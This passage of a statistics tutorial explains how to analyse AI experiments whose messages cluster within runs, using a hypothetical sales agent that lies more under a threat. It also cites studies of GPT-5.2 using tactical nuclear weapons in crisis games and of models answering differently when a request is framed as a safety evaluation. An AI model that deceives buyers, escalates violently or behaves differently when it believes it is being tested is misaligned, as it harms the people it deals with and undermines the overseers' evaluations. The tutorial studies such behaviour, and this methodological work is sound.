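The 2010 theorem covers one set of estimates of the same quantity, so it does not directly cover the sales experiment, where each run has only one condition and the threat's effect can't be estimated within a run. Ibragimov and Müller (2016), in *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, extended the approach to comparisons between treated and untreated clusters. As *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) describes it, their test uses Welch's t but sets the degrees of freedom to one less than the number of clusters in the smaller group. For the sales data that is 4 instead of 6, which raises the p-value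 to 0.16 and widens the interval to between −15 and 65 points.

Papers disagree on how few clusters this test can handle. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* cites an earlier proof that requires more than seven on each side, whereas *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster* describes the test as valid with only two treated clusters. This doesn't matter for runs of equal length from one prompt, because all runs in a condition then have the same variance. If the summaries are normal, t has exactly 4 degrees of freedom when A does not vary at all and 8 when A and B vary equally. Other variance ratios fall between these cases, so using 4 is always cautious. It can be too cautious, and *Placebo Inference with Clusters* criticises the method's low power.

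Normality is harder to defend. Ibragimov and Müller justify it by noting that each group's estimate is an average of many observations, and such averages tend towards a normal distribution. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker when observations within a group are strongly correlated. Messages in a run are strongly correlated if one early lie determines the next 19. Their theorem also covers some distributions with much heavier tails than the normal, but the ones they list are symmetric, unlike the run rates in condition A. When correlation within groups is strong, they suggest tests based on signs or ranks instead.

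A rank test replaces each run's rate with its position in the combined order of all ten runs. The exact version of the U-test gives a p-value of 0.12 for the sales data. The p-value would be the same if the most deceptive run in B had 20 deceptive messages instead of 14. Using ranks protects the result against a single extreme run, but the test then measures whether runs in B tend to rank higher, not whether their average rate is higher.

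### Matched pairs of runs

If the design matches each run in A with one in B, the experimenter subtracts one rate from the other and tests whether the average difference is zero. Suppose she had sold the same five items in both conditions and obtained the ten familiar counts in this arrangement:

| Item | Deceptive rounds in A | Deceptive rounds in B | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 14 | 60 points |
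| Camera | 0 | 3 | 15 points |
| Guitar | 0 | 5 | 25 points |
| Laptop | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| Sofa | 7 | 12 | 25 points |

The average difference is still 25 points, but its standard error falls from 14.3 to 9.9 points. This gives t = 2.53 with 4 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.065 and a confidence interval from −2 to 52 points. The standard error is smaller because items that led to more deception in A also tended to do so in B, and subtracting one run's score from the other's removes this shared variation.

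Each pair provides its own estimate of the threat's effect, so the 2010 theorem applies directly. When a treatment varies only between clusters, Ibragimov and Müller recommend this kind of grouping, with more than one cluster in each group so that every group includes both conditions. The same test suits an experiment with ten scenarios and several runs of each in both conditions. The analyst averages each scenario's runs within each condition and tests the ten differences between conditions with 9 degrees of freedom.

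Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 8, for ten unpaired runs with equal variance, to 4, for five pairs. This raises the critical value of t for a 95% confidence interval from 2.31 to 2.78. With five pairs, pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.3. Pairing runs by a shared environment seed that has little effect on the results would therefore make the interval slightly wider on average.

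### Reshuffling the labels

A permutation test does not assume normality. If the threat has no effect, each run would have had the same number of deceptive messages in either condition. When the experimenter has assigned runs to conditions at random, every way of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five was equally likely, so she can list them all to see how unusual the actual division is.

1. Put the ten counts together: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 12 and 14.
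2. List every way to choose five of them as group B. There are 252.
3. For each split, calculate the difference between the two group totals.
4. Count the splits in which this difference is at least as large as the real one, 25 messages, in either direction.

Ten runs, five per condition, can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. Of these splits, 38, including the real one, give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so the p-value is 38/252 = 0.15. With twenty runs per condition, there would be about 138 billion splits, but a random sample of 10,000 is accurate enough. Including the real split in the count ensures that the p-value cannot be zero.

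The number of possible splits limits how small the test's p-value can be. In an unpaired design with equal groups, the minimum is 2 divided by the number of splits, because the most extreme split and its mirror image always count. With matched pairs, the analyst may only swap the two labels within each pair, so there are far fewer arrangements.

| Runs per condition | Ways to split | Smallest two-sided p-value | Smallest with the same number of matched pairs |
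|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

With three runs per condition, a two-sided permutation test can't reach the 5% level, even when the groups don't overlap. A t-test can give a p-value of 0.001 with the same number of runs, but it assumes that the per-run values are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check.

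The permutation test is exact for the hypothesis that the threat changes nothing about any run. It is less reliable for the narrower hypothesis that the average rate is the same. A threat might leave the average unchanged but make some runs far more deceptive and others far more honest. A simple permutation test may then have the wrong false-positive rate, especially if the conditions have different numbers of runs. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) addresses this with a correction based on the variances of the two groups.

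The two kinds of test can disagree sharply. Suppose all five runs in A had been completely honest and the counts in B were unchanged. The difference would be 35 points, and Welch's test would give a p-value of 0.052 because B's runs still vary widely. The permutation test would give 0.008 because only the mirror-image split separates the groups as completely. An experimenter who looked at both results could pick the one she preferred, so she should name the test in her plan.

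Kahan, Jairath and colleagues (2013) published such a plan for the trial of transfusion policies in six hospitals, in *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*. They completed it before any investigator had access to the data. As a warning, they cite another trial, published the same year, that checked its results partway through but ignored those checks in its final analysis. It reported a significant main result, which a correct analysis would not have found.

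### Counting the runs that contain the behaviour

When each run is summarised by whether it contains the behaviour at all, the data are four counts, the numbers of runs with and without the behaviour in each condition. In the sales experiment, 3 of the 5 runs in A and all 5 in B contain a lie. Fisher's exact test is the permutation test for such counts. Two of the ten runs contain no lies, and there are 45 ways to choose which two. In 10 of these ways, both runs are in A, as in the actual data. In another 10, both are in B, which is equally extreme. The p-value is therefore 20/45 = 0.44.

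This p-value is much higher than the 0.13 from Welch's test, because the conditions differ mostly in how many lies a run contains. With five runs per condition, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the contrast is at least 1 in 5 against 5 in 5, which gives 0.048. A contrast of 1 in 5 against 4 in 5 gives 0.21.

A few runs can be enough to show a difference if the effect is nearly total. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of 6 game records without a deadline and in 8 of 8 with one. There are 2,002 ways to choose which five of the 14 records have no nuclear use, and only 6 of them put all five in the group without a deadline. No split in the other direction is as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is 6/2,002 = 0.003.

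That calculation treats the 14 records as independent, but two of the six records without a deadline are the two sides of GPT-5.2's single game against itself. Counting that game once leaves 1 in 5 without a deadline against 8 in 8 with one, and the p-value rises to 0.007.

A larger problem is that the scenarios differed along with the deadlines. For a claim about deadlines in general, the scenario is the independent unit, and there were only seven. There are at most 35 ways to divide seven scenarios into two groups of given sizes, so no permutation test on scenarios could give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029. The games are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the two sets of scenarios, but much weaker evidence that the deadlines were the reason.

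### A condition with a single run

Sometimes one condition is too expensive to run more than once. A single run gives no estimate of variance, so the variance must be estimated from the other condition. Suppose B consisted only of the run with 14 deceptive messages. If B's runs vary as much as A's, the standard error of the difference is 0.146 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.160, where 0.146 is the standard deviation in A. The difference of 60 points then gives t = 3.8 with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.02.

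In the full data, the standard deviation in B is about twice that in A. Allowing for this gives a standard error of 0.146 × √(4 + 1/5) = 0.299 and a p-value of 0.12. The single run in B cannot show which figure is right. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) makes the assumption about the relative variances an explicit input to the test. An experimenter with only one run in B can report how much more variable B would have to be for the result to lose significance. Here, B's standard deviation would have to be about 1.4 times A's, which would be hard to rule out.

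### When the behaviour never occurs

Five runs of 20 messages with no lies do not show that the risk of lying is zero. The t-test is no help here, because the run rates are all zero and so is their standard error.

If each run has a probability q of containing the behaviour, five independent runs all escape it with probability (1 − q)⁵. This equals 5% when q is 45%. At any higher risk, five clean runs would be an even rarer piece of luck, so 45% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the per-run risk. For k clean runs the bound is

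1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is close to 3/k once k is larger than about 20. Twenty clean runs give a bound of 14%. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and getting it down to 1% takes 299.

Someone who wrongly counted the 100 messages as independent would put k = 100 into the same formula and report an upper bound of 3%. That figure bounds the share of messages that are lies, while the 45% bounds the chance that a 20-message run contains at least one lie, so the 3% is not a more precise version of the 45%. If messages really were independent, the two bounds would be equivalent, because a 2.95% chance of a lie per message gives a 45% chance of at least one lie in 20 messages.

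The lower figure therefore depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose 45% of runs are deceptive in every message and the others in none. The per-message rate would be 45%, but five runs would all be clean 5% of the time. Without an assumption about how lies cluster within runs, five clean runs can't exclude any per-message rate up to 45%. Longer runs would not lower this bound, but each clean run would be more reassuring because it would include more opportunities to lie.

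### What the single number leaves out

Reducing a run to one number discards the differences between its rounds. Rutterford and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of cluster-level analysis, because the analysis cannot include covariates measured on individuals. Here the clusters are runs and the individuals are rounds. For example, the buyer may ask directly about defects in some rounds, and a run with many such questions gives the model more occasions to lie.

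In their plan for the transfusion trial, Kahan and colleagues avoid this problem by first fitting a regression to data from individual patients, including the patients' characteristics but not the treatment or the hospital. They use the regression to predict the number of events at each hospital, given its patients. Each hospital's summary is the observed number of events minus the predicted number, divided by its number of patients. They then compare these summaries between treatments.

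In the sales experiment, suppose messages are deceptive 40% of the time after a question about defects and 15% of the time otherwise. A run with 8 such questions has an expected count of 8 × 0.40 + 12 × 0.15 = 5 deceptive messages. If it contains 7, its adjusted summary is (7 − 5)/20 = 0.10. The experimenter then applies the t-test to the ten adjusted summaries. The adjustment is safe if a script fixes the questions in advance. If the buyer responds to what the seller writes, the threat may change the number of questions, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

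Some questions about rounds can be answered without adjustment. To find out whether the threat has a larger effect late in a conversation, she can subtract each run's rate in the first ten rounds from its rate in the last ten and compare these differences between conditions. Kahan and colleagues planned to test differences between groups of patients in the same way, with one difference per hospital.

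Giving every run the same weight can also waste information when run lengths differ greatly. Rutterford and colleagues recommend a weighted t-test in that case, but how much it helps depends on the intraclass correlation. If half the runs have 5 rounds and half have 100, and the correlation is 0.27 as in the sales data, equal weights make the variance of the average only 4% larger than the best possible weights would, because a long run is hardly more informative than a short one. With a correlation of 0.02, equal weights more than double the variance. If run length is linked to behaviour, changing the weights also changes which rate the experimenter estimates, so she should not choose them for precision alone.

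A run of several hundred rounds still counts as one observation, and cutting it into blocks that are each treated as a run can produce too many false positives. Ibragimov and Müller use blocks for data collected over time, but they assume that correlation fades as observations get further apart. In one of their simulations, with 128 time points and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours, the false-positive rate was 5.3% with four blocks and 10.2% with sixteen. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* found a similar problem in data on employees working from home or in an office. For one performance measure, eight blocks gave a p-value of 0.03, while two methods designed for data whose correlation fades slowly gave 0.14. If runs differ in some lasting way, blocks from the same run never become independent, however long they are.

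Skewed run summaries are the most common problem in small experiments on rare behaviour. The five run rates in condition A give a 95% confidence interval of −8% to 28% for that condition alone, although a rate cannot be negative. Calculating the interval from log-odds would keep it between 0% and 100%, but the log-odds are undefined for the two runs with no lies.

The interval can also be far too narrow. Suppose a model deceives in every message of 10% of its runs and is honest in the rest. In 59% of experiments with five runs, all five will be honest, and the t-interval for the deception rate will contain only zero. The experimenter should then report the 45% bound on the per-run risk instead.

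## Using cluster-robust standard errors and resampling whole runs

A researcher who does not want to reduce each run to one number can fit an ordinary regression to all 200 messages. She then replaces the usual standard error with a cluster-robust one, which treats the run as the independent unit.

### From residuals to a standard error

A regression predicts each round's outcome, here 1 for a deceptive message and 0 for an honest one, from the condition and any other features the researcher includes. With the condition as the only feature, the regression predicts 0.10 for every message in A and 0.35 for every message in B, so the estimated effect of the threat is again 25 percentage points. A residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. In B, the residual is 0.65 for a deceptive message and −0.35 for an honest one.

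The next step is to add up the residuals within each run. This gives the run's count of deceptive messages minus the expected count, which is 2 in A and 7 in B.

| Condition | Residual sums, run by run | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, −1, 0, 5 | 34 |
| B | −6, −4, −2, 5, 7 | 130 |

The squares add up to 164. Each condition has 100 rounds, so she divides by 100² to get a variance of 0.0164 and a standard error of 0.128. If she had squared each message's residual before adding, as an analysis that treats rounds as independent does, the total would have been only 31.75. The rest of the 164 comes from products of residuals from different rounds of the same run, which are mostly positive when those rounds resemble each other.

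The general formula also covers regressions with more features. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, trace it to work by Liang and Zeger in 1986 and Arellano in 1987. Without any correction for small samples, it is

V = (X′X)⁻¹ × (Σ X_g′ û_g û_g′ X_g) × (X′X)⁻¹

- X is a table with one row per round and one column per coefficient. Here the first column is 1 in every row, and the second is 1 for rounds in B and 0 for rounds in A.
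- X_g contains the rows of X that belong to run g, and û_g is the column of that run's residuals.
- The prime (′) swaps rows and columns, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.
- The sum Σ goes over all runs.
- V contains the variances of the coefficients on its diagonal. Their square roots are the cluster-robust standard errors.

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because the same matrix appears on both sides of the sum. For the sales data, the middle matrix has 164 in the top left and 130 in the other three entries. Multiplying the three matrices gives 0.0164 for the effect of the threat, as before.

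### What the extra rounds allow

The regression can include features that change from round to round. If a script fixes the buyer's questions, the researcher can add a column marking the rounds where the buyer asks about defects. She can also add the round number and its product with the condition, to test whether the effect of the threat grows during a conversation. The same formula gives the standard errors of these coefficients.

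When runs differ in length, an ordinary regression compares rates pooled across all rounds. Weighting each round by one divided by its run's length makes the regression compare averages of the runs' rates.

The method requires only that different runs are independent and that there are enough of them. As with a t-test on run rates, the researcher does not have to specify how rounds within a run are correlated.

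The cluster-robust correction also works with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In the sales data, the threat multiplies the odds of deception by 4.8, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.58. Without the correction, the standard error is 0.82 and the p-value is 0.054, close to the 0.051 from the ordinary regression.

### Why the standard error is too small with few runs

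The p-value of 0.051 looks like much stronger evidence than the 0.13 from Welch's test, although both analyses use the same ten runs. One reason for the difference is that the residuals measure distance from an estimated average, not the true one. An unusually deceptive run raises its own condition's average and so appears less unusual than it is. With five runs per condition, each run contributes a fifth of the average, and the squared residual sums are on average only four fifths as large as they should be. Using the normal distribution lowers the p-value further, because it ignores the uncertainty in a variance estimated from a few runs.

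The usual correction, known as CR1, multiplies the variance by

G/(G − 1) × (n − 1)/(n − c)

where G is the number of runs, n the number of rounds and c the number of coefficients. For the sales data this is 10/9 × 199/198 = 1.12. The variance needed a factor of 5/4, because each average rests on five runs rather than ten.

Bell and McCaffrey proposed a correction in 2002 that looks at how strongly each run affects its own prediction. As Pesaran and Xie set it out, it multiplies each run's residuals by M_g^(−1/2), where

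M_g = I − X_g(X′X)⁻¹X_g′

and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In the sales data this multiplies every residual sum by 1/√(1 − 1/5) = 1.118 and the variance by exactly 5/4. The result, known as CR2, is the same standard error as in Welch's test.

Bell and McCaffrey also proposed a stronger version, now called CR3 or the jackknife, which predicts each run from a regression fitted without it. In B, the four runs other than the one with 14 deceptive messages average 5.25, so that run's residual sum is 8.75 instead of 7.

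| Standard error | Value | Distribution used | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test on rounds | 0.059 | Normal | 0.00002 |
| Uncorrected (CR0) | 0.128 | Normal | 0.051 |
| Usual correction (CR1) | 0.135 | t, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.10 |
| Bias-reduced (CR2) | 0.143 | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.12 |
| Jackknife (CR3) | 0.152 | t, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.13 |

The 9 degrees of freedom follow the common rule of one less than the number of runs. The 8 degrees of freedom come from Bell and McCaffrey's approximation, which uses the design and assumes the errors have equal variance. Welch's test estimates the variances from the data and gives 6, so its p-value is slightly higher with the same standard error.

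If run rates are normally distributed with the same variance in both conditions, the false-positive rates follow from the t-distribution. The next table gives them for runs of 20 rounds and a test at the 5% level.

| Runs per condition | CR0, normal | CR1, t | CR2, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.5% | 8.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 5% |

Unequal run lengths make the bias worse, because a long run pulls the pooled rate towards its own rate. In the earlier example, one run had 8 deceptive messages out of 10 and another had 4 out of 40. Their pooled rate is 24%, with an uncorrected standard error of 16 points. CR2 raises the standard error to 28 points, mostly because the long run supplies 80% of the rounds and so largely determines the pooled rate it is compared with. Neither standard error is very useful with only two runs. The same bias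 occurs on a smaller scale whenever a few runs are much longer than the rest.

The original CR2 formula is undefined in some regressions with a separate intercept for each run. Such a regression suits an experiment that introduces the threat partway through a run, because the intercept removes the run's general level of deception. The intercept also forces the run's residuals to add up to zero, so M_g has no ordinary inverse. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing in fixed effects models* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) extends the correction to such cases. It also develops a small-sample test for several coefficients at once, which an experimenter needs when comparing more than two conditions.

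For the five matched pairs in the previous section, a regression with an intercept for each item and clustering by item gives a corrected standard error of 9.9 points, the same as the paired t-test. In balanced designs with nothing to adjust for, the corrected regression and the test on run summaries are the same analysis.

### When one condition has very few runs

Cluster-robust variance estimates can be biased when one condition has few runs, even if the total number of runs is large. Pesaran and Xie prove that the relative bias of the standard estimators shrinks in proportion to one divided by the number of clusters (here, runs) in the smaller of the two groups. With 20 runs of equal variance, the CR1 variance estimate averages 95% of the true variance if the runs are split ten and ten between conditions, but only 57% if they are split 18 and two.

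The degrees of freedom fall too. With 12 runs in A and three in B, the common rule (the number of runs minus one) gives 14, but Bell and McCaffrey's approximation gives about 3. The lower figure means an estimated effect has to be about 3.1 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of 2.1.

Cluster-robust standard errors fail when B has only one run. The regression fits that run's rate exactly, so the run's residuals sum to zero and it adds nothing to the estimated variance. For the run with 14 deceptive messages, CR1 gives a standard error of 6.4 points and a p-value of 0.0002. The t-tests in the previous section gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.12 for the same data, depending on the variance assumed for B. CR2 does not fix this, because multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero.

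The same problem can arise with 100 runs if a feature occurs in only two of them. For example, if the buyer threatens to call the police in only two conversations, the coefficient for that threat effectively depends on those two runs.

Pesaran and Xie propose a further correction whose remaining bias shrinks with the square of the number of clusters. In their simulations, this correction usually kept the false-positive rate close to 5%, but no method was best in every design. With very few treated clusters, their corrected variance can be negative. They find that adding untreated clusters makes little difference when only two clusters are treated.

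### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To respect the dependence within runs, it has to draw whole runs:

1. Draw five runs at random from A, putting each one back before the next draw, and do the same for B. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 rounds of every drawn run and recalculate the difference between the conditions.
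3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the range containing their middle 95% as the confidence interval.

Drawing individual rounds would assume that they are independent and give a standard error of only 5.6 points.

The whole-run bootstrap does not solve the problem of having few runs. With enough resamples, its standard error for the sales data is 0.128, which equals the uncorrected value, because it treats the five observed runs as the whole population. Its 95% interval is about 0 to 50 points, while Welch's is −10 to 60. For the any-occurrence rate in B, the bootstrap interval has zero width because every observed run contains a lie, so every resampled run does too.

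The analyst can also draw from all runs together, so the number in each condition varies. If only two of ten runs are in B, about 11% of the resamples will contain neither of them and give no estimate. A studentised bootstrap calculates a t-value in each resample and compares the observed t-value with these. It usually works better with small samples, but it needs a stable standard error in every resample.

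The bootstrap is most useful for quantities whose standard errors have no convenient formula, such as the median run rate or the largest gap among ten conditions. Lin recommends it as a check on other methods but warns against using it as the standard remedy when there are few clusters.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron and colleagues proposed a different procedure in 2008, which keeps every run in every artificial data set. In its usual form, the wild cluster bootstrap first assumes that the threat has no effect:

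1. Predict the same rate, 22.5%, for every message, and calculate the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each run. If it lands heads, keep all of that run's residuals. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the residuals to the predicted rate to make artificial outcomes, which need not be 0 or 1.
4. Fit the regression with the threat included and calculate its t-value with a cluster-robust standard error.
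5. Repeat, and count how often the artificial t-value is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Using one coin toss per run preserves the pattern of residuals within each run. Ten runs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs, so a computer can try them all. In the sales data, 122 of them give a t-value at least as extreme as the real one, for a p-value of 0.12. This agrees with the CR2 result even if the procedure uses uncorrected standard errors, because the same bias affects the real and artificial t-values.

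Six runs give only 64 combinations of signs. Two of these, the real data and the version with every sign flipped, always count towards the p-value, so it cannot be lower than 2/64 = 0.031. Pesaran and Xie cite work by Webb showing that, with 12 or fewer clusters, the procedure works better with six possible multipliers instead of two signs.

They also report that the wild bootstrap often does better than other methods but becomes unreliable when very few clusters are treated. With only one run in B, for example, the usual version gives a p-value of 0.16. Even if that run had been deceptive in all 20 messages, the p-value would only have fallen to 0.09, because the artificial data sets contain the same extreme run and often produce huge t-values as well. A variant that does not assume a zero effect in step 1 errs in the opposite direction. It gives a p-value of zero, because it starts from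 a perfect prediction for the single run and no combination of signs produces a t-value near the real one.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb developed newer versions in 2023. Pesaran and Xie say these are more reliable when clusters are few or very unequal.

### Clustered errors in model evaluation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for tests of language models. His clusters are groups of related questions, such as several reading questions about the same passage or one maths question asked in ten languages.

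His formula is the sandwich variance estimator for a simple average. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds the products of residuals from different questions in the same group. He applied it to Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 |
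| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 |

If all groups in a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply intraclass correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. To compare two models that answer the same questions, he applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

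Miller's formula has no correction for a small number of clusters. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, would make little difference in his examples, since with 250 clusters it raises the variance by only 0.4%. Someone using the formula for the standard error of a rate from five runs would need to raise the variance by 25%.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper, advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage in a reading test. Lin has since extended this advice to experiments in which a session or run is the cluster. When there are few clusters, he recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses over conventional cluster-robust standard errors. He also asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. He adds that no single number of clusters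 is always enough, because the number needed depends on the outcome, the correlation and how much cluster sizes vary.

### Ten thousand games of the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers running a large experiment can use these methods without worrying much about small-sample corrections. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player chose to cooperate or defect. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received a penalty of 10. Defecting is therefore always better for the individual, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

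The experimenters multiplied all penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. In standard game theory this changes only the units, so it should not affect behaviour. They crossed the ten scales with five models, five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" instructions, and ran ten games of each combination. This produced 10,000 games and, with two players and ten rounds per game, 200,000 decisions.

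For each model, Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the decisions and clustered the standard errors by game, so each cluster contained both players' decisions from every round. Cooperation varied with the scale in all five models. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate ranged only from 37% to 45%.

To measure the uncertainty of these ranges, they resampled whole games 1,500 times. The interval for Claude's 8.1-point range was 6.2 to 13.5 points. This interval can't be used to test whether the scale matters, because the highest of ten averages would exceed the lowest even if all the differences were due to chance. It extends further above 8.1 than below it, as expected when each resample adds noise to the ten averages and the range is the gap between the highest and lowest.

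Han and colleagues therefore tested the range by shuffling the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times. The p-value was 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005 for each of the other models, which is the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

They caution that clustering on the game accounts for the nested design less fully than a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for replicate and game. They regard their analysis as conservative, partly because the clustered intervals are wider than unclustered ones, but this is weak support because unclustered intervals are too narrow whenever rounds within a game resemble each other.

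Han and colleagues' second analysis is more convincing. Each set of ten games, one per scale, shared a model, a language, a pairing of instructions and the requested random seeds. The main analysis treated these matched games as independent. When the second analysis clustered by matched set, with 200 sets per model, every test of the scale remained significant. The evidence became stronger for Claude, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and weaker for Qwen3 and Grok. Larger clusters do not always produce larger standard errors, because comparing matched games removes the variation they share, as it does with matched pairs of runs.

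They also repeated the Gemini games at four scales. The new cooperation rates differed from the original ones by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 points, which are small differences compared with the 19-point range across scales.

### Twenty requests and a p-value of 0.050

Burnat and Davidson (2026) had far fewer clusters in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether models respond differently to a request presented as part of a safety evaluation. Their pilot used 20 requests, each in two wordings and three presentations: as an evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a neutral standalone request. Each model gave seven replies to each version. The requests are the clusters because the claim is about requests in general.

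One analysis used 1,680 replies from the open model OLMo-3, before and after its training to follow instructions, to test whether that training changed the effect of the evaluation wording relative to the neutral wording. For refusals, a logistic regression with clustered standard errors gave a p-value of 0.050. A studentised bootstrap, in which Burnat and Davidson resampled whole requests 1,000 times, gave 0.062.

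The choice of distribution explains most of this change, even without resampling. The p-value of 0.050 comes from a normal distribution, while a t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one less than the number of requests, gives 0.065 for the same coefficient and standard error. All three p-values indicate about equally strong evidence, but a researcher could call the result significant using only one of them.

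The p-value for harmful replies changed much more, from 0.025 to 0.18. After training, the model gave only 48 harmful replies, and 29 of them were to a single request. About 36% of resamples leave out any given request, and some of these data sets contained so few harmful replies that the standard error became unstable. The regression failed in 26 of the 1,000 resamples, which Burnat and Davidson excluded.

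They attribute the higher p-value to this known weakness of the bootstrap and keep 0.025 as their main figure for harm, noting that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. The bootstrap p-value is unreliable here, but the original p-value depends on a standard error from the same lopsided data, and a stable sign among resamples of 20 requests is weak evidence about requests outside the pilot. Neither figure is enough to establish whether the effect on harmful replies is real.

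Burnat and Davidson plan to make the clustered regression their main analysis once they have at least 480 requests. Until then, for comparisons within one model, they reduce each request to one difference between presentations and apply a rank test to the 20 differences. The rank test gives a p-value of 0.007 for the trained model's higher refusal rate under the evaluation wording than under the neutral one, compared with 0.001 from the clustered regression.

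## Fitting mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes the correlation within runs, whereas a cluster-robust standard error only allows for it. The model gives each run its own tendency towards deception, and the analyst estimates how much these tendencies vary. She can then estimate, for example, how much of the variation comes from the scenario and how much from differences between runs of the same scenario. The model's description may be wrong, though, and with only a handful of runs, she has little data to check it against.

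### A random intercept for each run

The simplest version adds one term to an ordinary regression:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Bᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- yᵢⱼ is 1 if message j in run i is deceptive and 0 if it is honest.
- Bᵢ is 1 for runs in condition B and 0 for runs in condition A.
- β₀ is the average rate in A, and β₁ is the effect of the threat. These are the fixed effects, which are unknown constants.
- uᵢ is the difference between run i and its condition's average. It is a random effect, meaning that the model treats these differences as draws from a normal distribution with variance V.
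- eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation between rounds of the same run, with variance W.

V and W are the between-run and within-run variances from the planning calculations. Analysts often write such models in the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R:

`deceptive ~ condition + (1 | run)`

In the model formula, the outcome goes to the left of the tilde and the fixed effects go to the right. In the term `(1 | run)`, the 1 stands for an intercept, and `| run` gives each run its own intercept.

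Each run needs its own label. If the data file numbers the runs 1 to 5 in both conditions, the software will treat run 1 in A and run 1 in B as a single run that included both conditions. If the runs in the sales data are numbered in the order listed, this mistake gives the threat's effect a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, even smaller than the 5.9 from the z-test that ignored runs.

### Why it matches the t-test on run rates

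Averaging the equation over the 20 rounds of a run gives

ȳᵢ = β₀ + β₁Bᵢ + uᵢ + ēᵢ

so each run's rate has variance V + W/20. The condition never changes within a run, so differences between rounds of the same run contain no information about the effect of the threat. All of that information is in the ten run rates. Because the runs are equally long, their rates also have equal variances, as Student's t-test assumes.

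With the earlier estimates of V and W, the effect has a standard error of 0.143, so t = 1.75 with 8 degrees of freedom and p = 0.12, the same as in the pooled t-test on run rates.

This equivalence holds only if the estimate of V is above zero and the software uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which corrects for estimating the two condition averages from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared differences between run rates and their condition averages by ten instead of eight, which lowers the standard error to 0.128, the same as the uncorrected cluster-robust one. By default, lme4 uses REML for linear models but fits logistic models by maximum likelihood.

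The model also assumes that V is the same in both conditions, so with very unequal numbers of runs it has the same weakness as Student's test. The analyst can give each condition its own variance by creating a column that is 1 in A and 0 in B, and another that is the reverse:

`deceptive ~ condition + (0 + inA | run) + (0 + inB | run)`

### The logistic version

A linear model doesn't describe yes-or-no outcomes well. In condition A, it implies that the runs' underlying deception rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so almost a third of runs would have a negative rate. This causes few problems when comparing average rates in a balanced experiment, but it matters for predictions about single runs and for rates near 0% or 100%.

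A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) avoids this by placing the random effect on the log-odds scale:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁Bᵢ + uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a message in run i is deceptive, and uᵢ has variance σ². In lme4, the analyst calls the function `glmer` with

`deceptive ~ condition + (1 | run), family = binomial`

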